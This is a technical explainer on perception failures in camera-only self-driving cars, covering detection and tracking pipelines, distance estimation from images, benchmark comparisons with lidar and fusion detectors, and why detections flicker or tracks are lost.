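# Perception Failures in Camera-Only Self-Driving Systems: Flicker, Lost Objects and Misjudged Distance

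## How a camera-only car builds its picture of the road

A self-driving system uses sensors and software to steer, accelerate and brake a car, with or without a person supervising. Perception is the part of the system that works out what is around the car and where. Most operators of driverless taxis use cameras, lidar and radar for perception. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser light, and radar measures distance and closing speed from reflected radio waves. Tesla uses only cameras, as does the Chinese carmaker XPeng in its robotaxi. A camera-only system has to estimate from images some things that the other sensors measure directly, especially distance.

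### From image to steering

An image reaches the car's computer as a grid of numbers recording the brightness and colour of each pixel. Tesla's cars have seven or eight cameras, each producing five-megapixel frames at a high rate, according to *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* by Ashok Elluswamy (2025), the head of the company's AI team. Engineers traditionally turned these numbers into a steering angle with a chain of separate programs for perception, prediction, planning and control. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), calls this the modular pipeline. Newer systems have partly abandoned it, but it is still the easiest way to understand the work a self-driving system has to do.

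The first step is detection. A neural network, trained on images in which people have marked cars, pedestrians and other objects, outputs a list of candidate objects for the current moment. Each detection has a class (such as "cyclist"), a bounding box and a confidence score, and the software keeps only those whose score clears a threshold. Raising the threshold removes more shadows and reflections mistaken for objects, but also discards more real pedestrians.

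A box drawn on the image does not give the object's distance, so the software must also place the object in space. *3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual format, a cuboid defined by seven numbers and a class label. The numbers are the three coordinates of its centre, its length, width and height, and the angle it faces. For something as small as a pedestrian or cyclist, an error of a few decimetres can make the detection count as a failure.

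Many systems locate objects on an overhead map, which researchers call a bird's-eye view. The network transfers the features it extracts from all the camera images onto one grid of the ground around the car, so that a lorry split between two images becomes a single object. To do this, the network has to estimate the depth of each part of each image.

Each detection describes a single moment, so tracking software links detections over time. It estimates where each known object should be in the next frame, looks for a detection near that spot, and updates the object's position and speed if it finds one. The resulting record is called a track, and the software deletes it if no matching detection appears for long enough. A prediction module then extends each track a few seconds into the future, often along several possible paths, and a planner picks a route and speed that keep the car clear of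 those paths. Control software turns the plan into steering, throttle and braking, and by then the next frames have arrived.

### End-to-end networks and the driver's screen

Such a chain is weakest where one module passes its output to the next. As Guan and colleagues observe, engineers may tune a perception module to score well on detection tests that have little to do with good driving, and a planner that receives only a list of boxes has no access to anything else in the image. End-to-end systems address this by training all the steps from sensors to driving together. In the simplest version, the network learns to reproduce a human driver's actions from recorded video. When its output is wrong, the training procedure passes the error back through the network and adjusts every layer, including the early ones that process the pixels.

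The term "end-to-end" covers very different designs. UniAD, a research system that Guan and colleagues treat as a turning point, still has recognisable parts for detection, tracking, mapping and prediction, but its designers trained them to serve the final plan. *PRIX* (2025) presents a camera-only network that drops the overhead map and computes a path from raw pixels. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs the largest American driverless taxi service, also trains its system end to end. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* describes three large components in Waymo's network. One fuses camera and lidar data into individual objects, a slower one interprets the scene as a whole, and a third chooses the action. Waymo's engineers can test the object component separately, which is one reason they give for keeping it.

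Tesla describes a system closer to a single network. Elluswamy says the network takes in video and other data, outputs the next action, and "no longer is doing explicit perception" of vehicles or road boundaries. In his example, 30 seconds of video from all the cameras amounts to roughly two billion units of input, which the network must reduce to two outputs, the next steering and acceleration.

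A Tesla's display shows small drawings of cars and pedestrians around the driver's own car, and the network can still produce such objects. In a later talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy (2026) listed vehicle detections, traffic lights and road boundaries among the extra outputs that engineers use for debugging, and compared them to reasoning traces that help the network reach the right action. But in 2025 he had called everything except the control actions "auxiliary". The display is therefore weak evidence of what the car is responding to. A lorry that jitters on the screen may be steady in the internal representation that determines the braking, and one that looks solid may have little influence there. Tesla's own description also deserves some caution, since Understanding AI suspects that the company, for marketing reasons, plays down how modular its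 system is.

End-to-end training doesn't eliminate perception errors. A network can still misjudge a distance and brake too late, even if it never represents that distance as an explicit number. But outsiders can no longer find the error by checking a list of bounding boxes. Most precise measurements of perception failure therefore come from published detectors and trackers, and how far they apply to Tesla's network can only be inferred.

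### Flicker, lost objects and range error

A braking decision depends on whether something is in the way and how soon the car will reach it, and perception errors can make either judgement wrong. The time to reach an object is roughly its distance divided by the closing speed, so a car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) is 2.5 seconds from a stationary car 50 metres ahead.

Flicker occurs when a detection appears, vanishes or changes class, size or position between frames without a matching change in the object. For example, the confidence score for a motorcycle in the next lane at dusk may waver around the detection threshold, so the system reports the motorcycle in one frame and drops it in the next. Trackers commonly wait for several detections before they open a track, to avoid reacting to noise. During that wait, the planner may treat the lane as empty and fail to brake when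 the motorcycle moves over. Flicker can also cause needless braking when a bounding box jumps. If the estimated position of a parked car shifts half a metre sideways between two frames a tenth of a second apart, the car seems to be pulling out at five metres per second. Smoothing over more frames reduces such jumps but slows the response to a car that really is pulling out.

A lost object is one that the system detected and then stopped tracking because something hid it. If a child walks behind a parked delivery van, the cameras can no longer see the child, the software's record expires, and the car approaches the van at full speed, even though the software had detected the child a few seconds earlier. Engineers call the blocked view "occlusion". They use "object permanence", a term from child psychology, for the ability to keep a record of hidden objects. But if the system keeps the record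 too long, the car brakes unnecessarily, for example when the child has already gone indoors.

Range error is the difference between the estimated and the true distance to an object. Suppose the system estimates that a stationary car 50 metres ahead is 65 metres away. At 20 metres per second, a planner that starts braking at a fixed estimated distance will start three quarters of a second late. If the system instead underestimates the distance to a car that is safely far ahead, it brakes hard for no reason. Drivers call it phantom braking when a car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there, and on a motorway it risks a collision from behind.

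### What cameras, lidar and radar measure

A camera measures the light arriving from each direction. It records colour and distinguishes directions very finely, which is why only cameras can read a traffic light or the words on a sign. It doesn't measure distance. Every point along a line of sight lands on the same pixel, so a small object nearby and a large one far away can produce the same image. Mao and colleagues note that depth estimated from images normally has large errors, and that detection gets much harder at night or in fog. A camera also needs light from the sun, street lamps or the car's own headlights.

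Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness doesn't affect it. The unit sends out a laser pulse and times the echo, and the distance is the speed of light multiplied by half the delay. An object 60 metres away returns the pulse after about 400 billionths of a second. Each echo gives a distance, a horizontal angle, a vertical angle and a signal strength, and many thousands of echoes together form a three-dimensional "point cloud". The beams spread apart as they travel, so only a few may hit a distant pedestrian. Waymo (2026) describes using short-range lidars in its current system to attach accurate distances to what the cameras show. This is an example of sensor fusion, which combines data from different sensors into one estimate.

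Radar uses radio waves, which pass through fog, spray and dust far better than visible light. It measures distance from the delay of the echo and closing speed from the Doppler effect, the shift in frequency caused by motion towards or away from the sensor. At the 77 gigahertz common in car radars, a closing speed of 20 metres per second shifts the echo by about 10 kilohertz, so a single measurement gives the speed. A camera-only system has to estimate that speed from changes in the image over time. Radar has traditionally measured direction only coarsely, so it may detect something solid ahead without distinguishing a stopped car from a sign above the road. Newer imaging radars, such as Waymo's, also resolve an object's size.

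### Which cars carry which sensors

Teslas used to have a forward radar and twelve ultrasonic sensors, which detect nearby objects by timing echoes of sound. Tesla began removing the radar from Model 3 and Model Y cars for North America with deliveries in May 2021, Electrek reported. In July, version 9 of its "Full Self-Driving" software stopped using radar input, as IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* reported at the time. The Model S and Model X for North America lost their radar in mid-February 2022, according to InsideEVs. Tesla reasoned that roads are designed for drivers who use their eyes, according to Electrek's summary (2022).

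Tesla removed the ultrasonic sensors next. It announced in October 2022 that new Model 3 and Model Y cars would come without them, and that the Model S and Model X would follow in 2023 (Ro, 2022, *Tesla to completely remove ultrasonic sensors from its cars*). Owners lost some functions at first with both changes. CarExpert noted that cars without radar initially had a lower top speed for automatic steering, and that Tesla promised to restore the features lost with the ultrasonic sensors through software updates. Older Teslas with radar also drive themselves on cameras alone (Nedelea, 2024, *Tesla Bet On 'Pure Vision' For Self-Driving*), and in June 2023 Tesla issued instructions for switching off the radar in Model S cars of 2021 and 2022 (*Disable Front Radar Sensor*, 2023). "Camera-only" refers to how the cars view the road, since they still have satellite positioning, motion sensors and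 a camera facing the driver.

By late 2026, both approaches were carrying paying passengers. Tesla launched the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, in Austin in September and in Dallas in November. Xinhua's *Tesla launches driverless Cybercab service in U.S. Austin* (2026) reported that the company had 420 autonomous vehicles registered in Texas, including 45 Cybercabs. According to Kothari's *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*, Model Y robotaxis serve six other cities in Texas and Florida, while drivers supervise those in the San Francisco Bay Area.

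Waymo's sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, which Waymo (2024) says can see up to 500 metres. The previous generation had 29 cameras and five lidars, Electrek reported, so Waymo too has been removing sensors, though it has kept all three kinds. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide also combine several kinds of sensor, though the source for this is only a commentator's post, *特斯拉Robotaxi纯视觉路线对比友商多传感器融合，优劣势分析* (奇闻风向标, 2026). XPeng's robotaxi, by contrast, relies on cameras alone, and the company hopes to run it without a safety driver in 2027, Schock (2026) reported in *Xpeng Yoyo*. XPeng won approval in October 2026 for robotaxi trials with passengers across Guangzhou.

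### Driver assistance and driverless operation

The engineering body SAE International sorts automation into levels from 0 to 5. Level 2 is driver assistance, in which the system steers and controls speed while a human driver supervises at all times. At Level 3, the driver may look away but must take over on request. Level 4 is driverless operation, in which the system handles all the driving within a defined area or set of conditions and needs no human to step in. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the product that private owners use, is Level 2. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, is investigating the system's crashes in poor visibility. It opened the investigation with *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024).

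The levels describe how responsibility is divided between the driver and the system, not how well the system drives. Tesla's *Article 39*, a submission to European regulators, stresses that the level reflects the manufacturer's design intention, and XPeng's trial counts as Level 4 even with a safety driver aboard. Elluswamy said in 2025 that the Cybercab would run on the same neural networks as Tesla's other cars. The same perception error can therefore have quite different results in supervised and driverless cars. In a supervised car, an attentive driver can brake for the motorcycle that the system lost, or press the accelerator to override phantom braking. A Cybercab passenger can press a stop button, but the car pulls over only once it is safe to do so, which is too late to correct an error that unfolds in two seconds.

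### nuScenes, Waymo Open and average precision

To measure perception errors, researchers need recordings in which the true position of every object is known. They fit a car with cameras and lidar, drive it around, and have people mark three-dimensional boxes in the data. A camera-only detector then receives just the images, and researchers compare its output with the marked boxes. Two collections from 2020 dominate the studies of camera perception, and both include night and rain. Mao and colleagues list their sizes:

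| | nuScenes | Waymo Open |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of driving | 5.5 | 6.4 |
| Camera images | 1.4 million | 1 million |
| Lidar scans | 400,000 | 230,000 |
| Marked 3D boxes | 1.4 million | 12 million |
| Object classes | 23 | 4 |
| Places | Singapore, USA | USA |

The standard score is mean average precision (mAP). It rests on two quantities: precision, the share of reported objects that are real, and recall, the share of real objects that the detector reports. Lowering the confidence threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision sums up that trade-off for one class of object as the area under the curve of precision against recall:

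AP = ∫₀¹ max_{r′ ≥ r} p(r′) dr

Here p(r′) is the precision at recall r′, and taking the maximum smooths out dips in the curve. The mean over all classes is mAP, and a perfect score is 1.

In nuScenes, a detection matches a real object if their centres lie within a set distance of each other. A car that the detector recognises but places farther than that from its true position counts as both a false detection and a miss, which is one way range error lowers the scores of camera-only detectors. Mao and colleagues point out that missing an object right in front of the car may lower the score about as much as missing one far away, although the first is much more dangerous. The score also doesn't depend on the order of the frames, so a detector that loses every car for one frame in ten can score the same as one that never finds a tenth of the cars.

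## How distance is read from images, and how large the errors are

A camera image shows the direction of every object in view, but software must infer distance from indirect clues. The simplest clue is apparent size. A car looks half as tall at 100 metres as it does at 50, so if the car's true height is known, software can calculate the distance from its height in the image.

### Distance from apparent size

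The conversion uses similar triangles. Rays from the top and bottom of the car cross at the lens and continue to the sensor, so the triangle inside the camera has the same shape as the much larger one outside. Let H be the car's true height, Z its distance, h the height of its image in pixels and f the focal length of the lens, also in pixels. Then h/f = H/Z, and therefore

Z = fH/h

Suppose f is 2,000 pixels and the car is 1.5 metres tall. Its image is 60 pixels tall at 50 metres and only 30 pixels tall at 100 metres. Differentiating the formula gives the size of the distance error ΔZ that results from a small error Δh in the measured height:

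ΔZ ≈ Z²/(fH) × Δh

An error of one pixel shifts the distance estimate by about 0.8 metres at 50 metres and 3.3 metres at 100 metres. Doubling the distance quadruples the error because one pixel becomes twice as large a share of the object's image, so the percentage error doubles, and it applies to twice the distance.

A sharper camera reduces the error, but doubling the distance still quadruples it. *TruckDrive* (Ghilotti, Palladin and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset recorded from a lorry, mostly on American highways, with cameras that spread 3,848 pixels across 52.8 degrees. That works out to a focal length of about 3,900 pixels and an error of 1.7 metres per pixel for the same car at 100 metres. At 200 metres, the error is back up to nearly 7 metres per pixel.

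The formula also needs the car's true height, which the software can only estimate from the type of vehicle it has detected. If it assumes 1.65 metres for a car that is 1.5 metres tall, it calculates a distance of 110 metres instead of 100. A 10 per cent error in height causes a 10 per cent error in distance, at any range and however sharp the camera.

Pixel errors affect speed estimates more than distance estimates. When a car stays 100 metres from the camera, the software might measure its height in the image correctly in one frame and be one pixel off in the next, 0.1 seconds later. The estimated distance then jumps by 3.3 metres, so the car appears to be moving towards or away from the camera at 33 metres per second, or about 120 km/h. Good software locates edges to a fraction of a pixel, but even an error of a tenth of a pixel produces a false speed of 3.3 metres per second, so trackers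 have to filter the readings over many frames.

Engineers understood these limits long before neural networks became the usual way to estimate distance. In *Vision-based ACC with a single camera*, Stein, Mano and Shashua (2003) worked out how imaging geometry limits the accuracy of distance and closing-speed estimates in a single-camera cruise-control system, which they drove for thousands of miles on highways.

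### Distance from the road surface

Software can avoid guessing an object's size if it can see where the object touches the road. On a flat road, points farther away appear higher in the image, closer to the horizon. If the camera sits at a height C above the road, a point y pixels below the horizon is at the distance

Z = fC/y

With a camera 1.4 metres up and the same lens as before, the bottom of a car at 100 metres appears 28 pixels below the horizon. The error again grows with the square of the distance. *Estimating distance to an object using a sequence of images* (Stein, Ferencz and Avni, 2007), a patent application by the driver-assistance company Mobileye, attributes it mainly to mistakes in locating the car's bottom edge and the horizon, and to roads that aren't flat. If the nose of the car carrying the camera dips by a tenth of a degree and the software doesn't detect it, the horizon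 is off by 3.5 pixels, and the car at 100 metres seems to be at 114 metres, or at 89 if the nose rises instead.

The patent application's remedy combines this method with apparent size. The software uses the road-based distance to calculate the width of the car ahead in each frame. It then averages the width over many frames, because the width stays constant while the distance changes. The averaging is done with a Kalman filter, which weighs each new measurement against the running estimate. The software then calculates distance from the averaged width and the latest image. For pedestrians it uses height, because a person's width in the image changes as they turn. The width estimate is worst when a vehicle first appears far away and its image is smallest, and improves as the vehicle gets closer.

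Ali (2020), in *Real time vehicle distance estimation using single view geometry*, tested a road-based method against lidar on three public datasets. The method found the horizon from the lane boundaries and the camera's height from the known width of a lane. Its root-mean-square error, an average that gives extra weight to large errors, was between 6.1 and 7.3 metres. The method beat the learned methods in the comparison on two of the three datasets.

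### Two cameras, or one that moves

A stereo pair needs no assumption about the object's size or the road. An object appears at slightly different positions in the two images, and this difference, the disparity d, shrinks as the object gets farther away. For cameras a distance b apart, *Object-Centric Stereo Ranging for Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the formula

Z = fb/d

One pixel of error in the disparity produces a distance error of Z²/(fb), which is the earlier error formula with the spacing of the cameras, b, in place of the height of the car. The cameras are usually much closer together than a car is tall, so the error is larger. For a pair 30 centimetres apart with the same 2,000-pixel focal length, the disparity at 100 metres is only six pixels, and a one-pixel error changes the measured distance by about 17 metres. Stereo software has to match the images to within a quarter of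 a pixel to reduce the error to 4 metres. But it can measure the distance to a mattress on the road as well as to a car. *High-Definition 5MP Stereo Vision Sensing for Robotics* (2026) tested a stereo sensor with five-megapixel images and found that the average error grew with distance and stayed below a metre out to about 20 metres.

A single moving camera also gets a second view, from a little farther along the road. Consider a road sign 100 metres ahead and 4 metres to the side. It appears 80 pixels from the centre of the image, and 100 pixels once the car has driven 20 metres closer. The car measures how far it has driven, so the software can calculate the distance to the sign, and an error of one pixel changes the answer by only about 4 metres. But the method works badly straight ahead, where the danger is usually greatest, because the centre of an object on the line of travel doesn't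 shift in the image. It also requires the object to stay still. If another car moved between the two views, the software can't separate the two vehicles' motion using the shift alone.

### Learned depth

Current camera-only detectors use a neural network to weigh these cues. Engineers train it on images paired with the correct distances, usually from lidar, and it learns whatever patterns predict distance, including typical sizes, points of contact with the road and the layout of streets. *Bridging Perspectives* (2025) describes one such detector, DualViewDistill. For each part of the image, the network assigns probabilities to a series of possible distances. It then spreads the visual features along the line of sight according to those probabilities and adds them to the overhead map. Lidar supplied the correct distances in training, but the finished detector uses only the cameras.

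A network can combine cues that older programs used one at a time, without a hand-written rule for choosing between them. But it gets no more pixels than they did, and its knowledge of size comes from the objects in its training data. Two results from 2026 suggest that overall scale is still a weakness. *Sparse-LiDAR Prompting of Monocular Geometry Foundations* (2026) gave a general-purpose depth network a sparse set of lidar distances along with each image, and the relative error between 100 and 150 metres fell by roughly 39 to 51 per cent. The images were synthetic, so the gain on real roads may differ. *Leveraging Previous-Traversal Point Cloud Map Priors for Camera-Based 3D Object Detection* (2026) gave a camera detector a stored 3D map from earlier drives. The map contained only fixed surroundings and no other cars, yet the detector placed cars more accurately, presumably because buildings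 and kerbs at known distances served as reference points.

### Time to contact

For avoiding a collision, the time left often matters more than the distance, and a camera can measure that time without knowing the distance at all. An approaching object grows in the image. If V is the closing speed, differentiating h = fH/Z shows that the image grows at a rate of fHV/Z² pixels per second. Dividing the height of the image by this rate gives

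h ÷ (growth rate of h) = Z/V

This ratio is the time to contact, assuming the closing speed stays the same. Both f and H have cancelled out, so the object's size doesn't affect the result. For example, a stationary car 50 metres ahead of a car travelling at 20 metres per second has an image 60 pixels tall. A tenth of a second later it is 48 metres away and its image is 62.5 pixels tall. The image has grown at 25 pixels per second, and 60 divided by 25 is 2.4 seconds, exactly the time left from 48 metres.

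Dagan, Mano and colleagues built a warning system on this principle, described in *Forward collision warning with a single camera*. They computed the time to contact directly from the size and position of vehicles in the image, which they called the natural measurements for a vision system. This is a serious point in favour of cameras, because a network that always places cars 10 per cent too far away will also overestimate their closing speed by 10 per cent, and the two errors cancel in the time to contact. If the obstacle is stationary, the closing speed is the car's own speed, which the car measures at its wheels. Multiplying that speed by the time to contact gives the distance without any guess about the obstacle's size.

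The method still depends on small changes in the image. At 100 metres the car in the example grows by only 0.6 pixels in a tenth of a second, which measurement errors can easily hide. Over a full second it grows by 7.5 pixels, but waiting that long leaves less time to react, and a one-pixel error can still turn a true time to collision of 4.0 seconds into an estimate anywhere from 3.5 to 4.6. A turning vehicle can also appear to widen without getting any closer.

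Some driving decisions need the actual distance. When one car follows another at the same speed, the image of the car in front doesn't grow, and the time to contact is infinite whether the gap is 50 metres or 5. For this reason, Stein and colleagues' patent application separates collision warnings, which can use changes in scale, from adaptive cruise control and the monitoring of following distance, which need the actual distance.

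### Camera-only, lidar and fusion detectors on nuScenes

The nuScenes benchmark gives the most direct comparison of published detectors. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) explains that the mAP score averages the results for four matching distances (0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres). The benchmark counts vehicles only up to 50 metres away, pedestrians and two-wheelers up to 40, and traffic cones and barriers up to 30. A separate metric gives the average position error of matched detections.

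The table lists some of the highest published scores on the benchmark's test set. The camera-only results come from *CAM3DNet* (2026) and *Bridging Perspectives*. The lidar score is for LION and comes from HyperAI's *3D Object Detection On Nuscenes Lidar Only*. LION set a new record among lidar detectors, according to *LION* (2024). The fusion results, for systems that combine lidar with cameras, come from *BEVDilation* (2025) and a comparison in *MambaFusion* by Narayanan, Sai and colleagues (2026).

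| Detector | Sensors | mAP | Average position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM3DNet | Cameras | 0.571 | 0.46 m |
| DualViewDistill | Cameras | 0.621 | 0.36 m |
| Far3D | Cameras | 0.635 | 0.43 m |
| LION | Lidar | 0.698 | – |
| BEVDilation | Lidar and cameras | 0.731 | 0.25 m |
| MV2DFusion | Lidar and cameras | 0.745 | 0.25 m |
| MV2DFusion, several models combined | Lidar and cameras | 0.779 | 0.24 m |

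The best camera-only detectors now score well above PETRv2, a well-known camera-only design from 2023 that scored 0.456 on the same test. They also score well above SECOND, a lidar detector from 2018, for which *BEVDilation* lists a score of 0.528. Part of the improvement comes from larger image networks, which a car's computer may not be able to run fast enough.

Camera-only detectors still trail systems with lidar substantially. The best single fusion model leads the best camera-only model by 0.11 in mAP, and the position error of the most accurate camera-only detector in the table is nearly 50% larger than that of the fusion detectors. BEVDilation's position error effectively reflects the accuracy of lidar alone, because the detector uses images only to find candidate objects and takes their exact positions from lidar data. Cameras improve fusion systems' mAP more than their distance accuracy,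 since a few scattered lidar points may not show whether an object is a motorcycle or a bicycle.

Radar makes a smaller difference in these comparisons. *CAM3DNet* lists two detectors that combine cameras and radar, with position errors of 0.39 and 0.42 metres. Camera-only detectors with the same image network have errors of 0.41 to 0.54 metres, so the best of them is about as accurate as the weaker camera-radar detector.

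The average error of 0.36 metres, which is small for a car planning to stop 50 metres away, leaves out every detection that failed to match a real object, such as a pedestrian placed ten metres too far away. The test also stops at 50 metres, and the geometry makes distance harder to judge from images beyond that range.

### How the errors grow with distance

The benchmark for Waymo's dataset shows the effect of range error more directly. It has a score for camera-only detectors that tolerates errors along the line of sight, and a companion score that deducts credit for them. *CAM3DNet* reports both scores for six camera-only detectors, on objects up to 75 metres away. The paper's own detector drops from 0.576 on the first score to 0.413 on the second, and all six lose between 27 and 30 per cent. The detectors had recognised these objects and got their directions about right, so the loss is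 a fair measure of misjudged distance.

*CAM3DNet* also reports results on Argoverse 2, a dataset with a range of up to 150 metres. Its mAP there is 0.266, less than half its nuScenes score, and its average position error is 0.81 metres, up from 0.46 on nuScenes. The two datasets also contain different objects, and the detector used smaller images on Argoverse 2, so distance isn't the only cause.

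Testing whether errors grow as the geometry predicts requires separate error figures for each range of distances. *Selection, Not Fusion* (2026) reports these for a network that estimates the depth of every pixel in nuScenes images. The network uses radar as well as cameras, so it should, if anything, do better than cameras alone. The two right-hand columns below scale its error at 20 to 30 metres to the other distances, one in proportion to distance and the other in proportion to the square of distance, using the midpoint of each band.

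| True distance | Measured average error | In proportion to distance | In proportion to its square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30 m | 1.57 m | 1.57 m | 1.57 m |
| 30–40 m | 2.54 m | 2.20 m | 3.08 m |
| 40–50 m | 3.82 m | 2.83 m | 5.09 m |
| 50–60 m | 5.54 m | 3.45 m | 7.60 m |

The measured error grows faster than the distance but more slowly than its square. A mixture of the two errors derived earlier would produce this pattern, since the distance error from a wrong guess about size grows in proportion to distance, and the error from a fixed pixel error grows with its square. On the same work's second dataset, however, the average error rises from 2.00 to 4.33 metres over the same bands, almost exactly in proportion to distance. The square law is a good guide to the effect of a fixed pixel error, but it doesn't predict a trained network's total error very well.

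At short range, other errors can be much larger than the pixel error. *MapAnything* (2025) tested general-purpose depth networks on traffic signs up to 30 metres away. One of them, DepthPro, had a typical error of 2.3 metres for signs 5 to 10 metres from the camera, rising to 5 metres at 25 to 30. Another, Metric3D, was about 9 metres out even at close range. A one-pixel error amounts to a few centimetres at 10 metres, so these networks must have misjudged the scale of the scene, or the error came from some other step in locating the signs. Networks trained for one set of car cameras should do much better.

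Some errors are also far larger than the average. In the second dataset of *Selection, Not Fusion*, the estimated distance was within 1.64 metres of the true distance for half of the pixels at 50 to 60 metres, but it was off by more than 41 metres for one in a hundred. In one nuScenes scene, the network split the front of a warehouse 60 to 75 metres away into two parts, placing one at 30 to 50 metres and the other at 80. A planner can tolerate an error of 1.64 metres at that range, since a car moving at 20 metres per second covers that distance in less than a tenth of a second. A wall that appears 30 metres too close could make the car brake hard.

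Large errors at long range tend to be underestimates. At 50 to 60 metres on nuScenes, the network's estimates were on average 3.9 metres too short. Schwarzkopf, Immel and colleagues (2026), in *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving*, found the same bias in single-camera depth networks at much greater distances. They recorded their dataset in three German cities, using lidar with a range of more than 400 metres. All the single-camera methods whose output they compared underestimated long distances, starting somewhere between 75 and 125 metres. They blame the training data, in which nearby lidar returns far outnumber distant ones.

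Underestimating the distance to far objects can make the car brake early, but it also distorts estimates of closing speed that are based on the change in distance. Suppose a network estimates that a stationary lorry 150 metres away is at 110 metres, then estimates its distance correctly at 75 metres. The car has travelled 75 metres, but the estimated distance has fallen by only 35. A planner that uses this change to calculate closing speed would get less than half the true value. Measuring how quickly the lorry grows in the image would avoid this error, and a network that processes several frames may learn to do so.

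Highway driving needs good estimates at these distances. According to Ghilotti and colleagues, a fully loaded lorry at 120 km/h takes 150 to 200 metres to stop, while a perception range of 80 metres gives it only 2.4 seconds of warning. When they tested leading models on their highway data, performance in 3D tasks fell by 31 to 99 per cent beyond 150 metres. They concluded that current network designs and training methods can't close this gap. Far more long-range training data would probably help, as it would with the bias Schwarzkopf and colleagues found, but distant cars would still cover few pixels in the image.

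Lidar detectors also get worse with distance, because fewer of their beams hit each object. *AevaScenes* (2026) tested CenterPoint, a standard lidar detector, on a long-range lidar dataset. From a single scan, its average precision for vehicles was 0.64 within 100 metres and 0.65 from 100 to 200 metres, but only 0.33 from 200 to 400. It therefore held up over the range in which single-camera depth estimates begin to fall short. The lidar also measured the speed of each point, and giving the detector this information raised the 200–400 metre figure to 0.67.

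### Unusual objects and what an average hides

A single score for a dataset combines results for easy and hard objects. BEVDilation, which uses both lidar and cameras, scores 0.904 for cars on nuScenes but 0.391 for construction vehicles, which are rarer and vary more in shape. Lidar measures the distance to a vehicle's surface, so the low score for construction vehicles must come largely from trouble recognising them and finding their centres. A camera-only detector has the same problems and must also estimate the distance to vehicles whose size it may not have learned.

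Objects outside the benchmark's ten scored classes don't affect the result. The classes cover ordinary traffic, construction vehicles, cones and barriers. A detector could place a fallen ladder or a loose horse at twice its true distance and keep the same mAP. For such objects, a network has no reliable size to use and must rely on the road surface or the car's own motion. The road surface can fail as a cue if the object is hanging from a lorry, and motion can fail if the object lies directly in the car's path.

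The scores also measure distance to an object's centre, although a car has to stop before it reaches the nearest surface. If a detector places the centre of a trailer correctly but makes the trailer two metres too short, the rear end is a metre closer than estimated. Mao and colleagues describe two measures that partly address this. One compares the true and estimated distances to the object's nearest boundary. The other compares the plans that a planning program makes from the detections and from the true positions, though the result depends on the quality of the planner.

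Errors caused by assuming the wrong size can go unnoticed even within a familiar class. The nuScenes labels distinguish children from adults, but the benchmark scores both as pedestrians. A 1.1-metre child 30 metres away has the same height in the image as a 1.7-metre adult 46 metres away, so a network could mistake one for the other. If the child's feet are visible, the network can correct the mistake from their position on the road. If a parked car hides the feet, it has to rely on the child's proportions and movement. Since most pedestrians in traffic are adults, a network could misjudge the distance to many children with little effect on its average score.

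## Detections that flicker from frame to frame

The accuracy scores in the previous section measure detection in each frame separately. A moving car has to locate the same objects many times a second, and its detector may find a waiting cyclist in one frame and miss the cyclist in the next, even though nothing on the road has changed.

### Why detections come and go

The simplest cause is a confidence score close to the threshold. Suppose the software keeps only detections that score above 0.5, and a distant cyclist's score averages 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.05 between frames. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the software drops the cyclist in about 34 per cent of frames. With an average of 0.60, it would drop the cyclist in only 2 per cent.

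The score varies because no two frames are identical. *Albireo* (Taherin, Cano and colleagues, 2026) attributes brief misses to partial hiding, changes in lighting, motion blur and changes in apparent size. *Towards Stable 3D Object Detection* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2024) also cites sensor noise and computations that can give slightly different results for the same input. Small objects are especially vulnerable. If a pedestrian is only 20 pixels tall in the image, a half-pixel shift changes the brightness of many pixels along the pedestrian's edges.

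When an object is partly hidden, its confidence score can rise and fall repeatedly. As a pedestrian walks behind a hedge, gaps in the leaves reveal a shoulder, then nothing useful, then a head and an arm. The next section covers objects that disappear completely.

A detection can also change class while staying in the same place. A person pushing a bicycle looks partly like a pedestrian and partly like a cyclist, so the two classes can have nearly equal scores, and a tiny change in the image can switch which is higher. If the tracker links only detections of the same class, it then starts a new track with no record of the person's speed, as happened before Uber's fatal crash in 2018. *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* (2026) measured class changes in drone video. With one network, 26 per cent of the compared pixels changed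 class between sampled frames, even after correction for the drone's movement. That network chooses from an open-ended set of labels, so a car's detector trained on a few road classes should change class much less often.

Flicker is common in ordinary driving video. Taherin and colleagues ran three detectors on 200 dashcam clips at five frames per second. With their main detector, at least one established object had no matching detection in 61 per cent of the frames it processed. The figure for the other two was 56 per cent. Some of those objects had probably gone behind something, and busy scenes contain many objects that a detector could miss. With ten objects in view, a miss rate of 9 per cent for each would produce the 61 per cent figure.

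### How a tracker fills the gaps

When a tracker finds no detection near an object's predicted position, it can continue the track for a while on the prediction alone. Its designers have to decide how many detections should start a track and how many missed detections should end one.

*WASABI* (Uchida, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026), from the carmaker Sony Honda Mobility, gives a full set of such rules. The software it describes tracks lanes instead of vehicles, ten times a second. A newly detected piece of lane starts as a tentative track. Three consecutive matches make the track established, but a single miss before then deletes it. An established track that loses its match becomes "temporarily lost", and the software then tolerates as many misses as the number of times it has detected the lane. A lane the car has followed for some time therefore survives a longer gap than one that has just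 appeared.

A simpler rule makes the arithmetic easier. Suppose a tracker receives 10 frames per second and deletes a track after five consecutive misses. If the detector misses an object in 30 per cent of frames, and each miss is independent of the others, the chance that it misses all of any five given frames is

0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024

or about 0.24 per cent. Each second brings new chances for such a run, so the tracker would lose the object about once a minute on average. With a miss rate of 10 per cent, it would lose the object only once in about three hours.

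But misses usually aren't independent. Low sun that blinds the camera in one frame will probably still blind it a tenth of a second later. One second of glare that hides the object from the detector causes ten misses in a row, so the tracker will delete the track halfway through. A detector that misses few frames overall can lose an object just as surely as a poor one, because the length of the gaps matters more than the share of frames missed.

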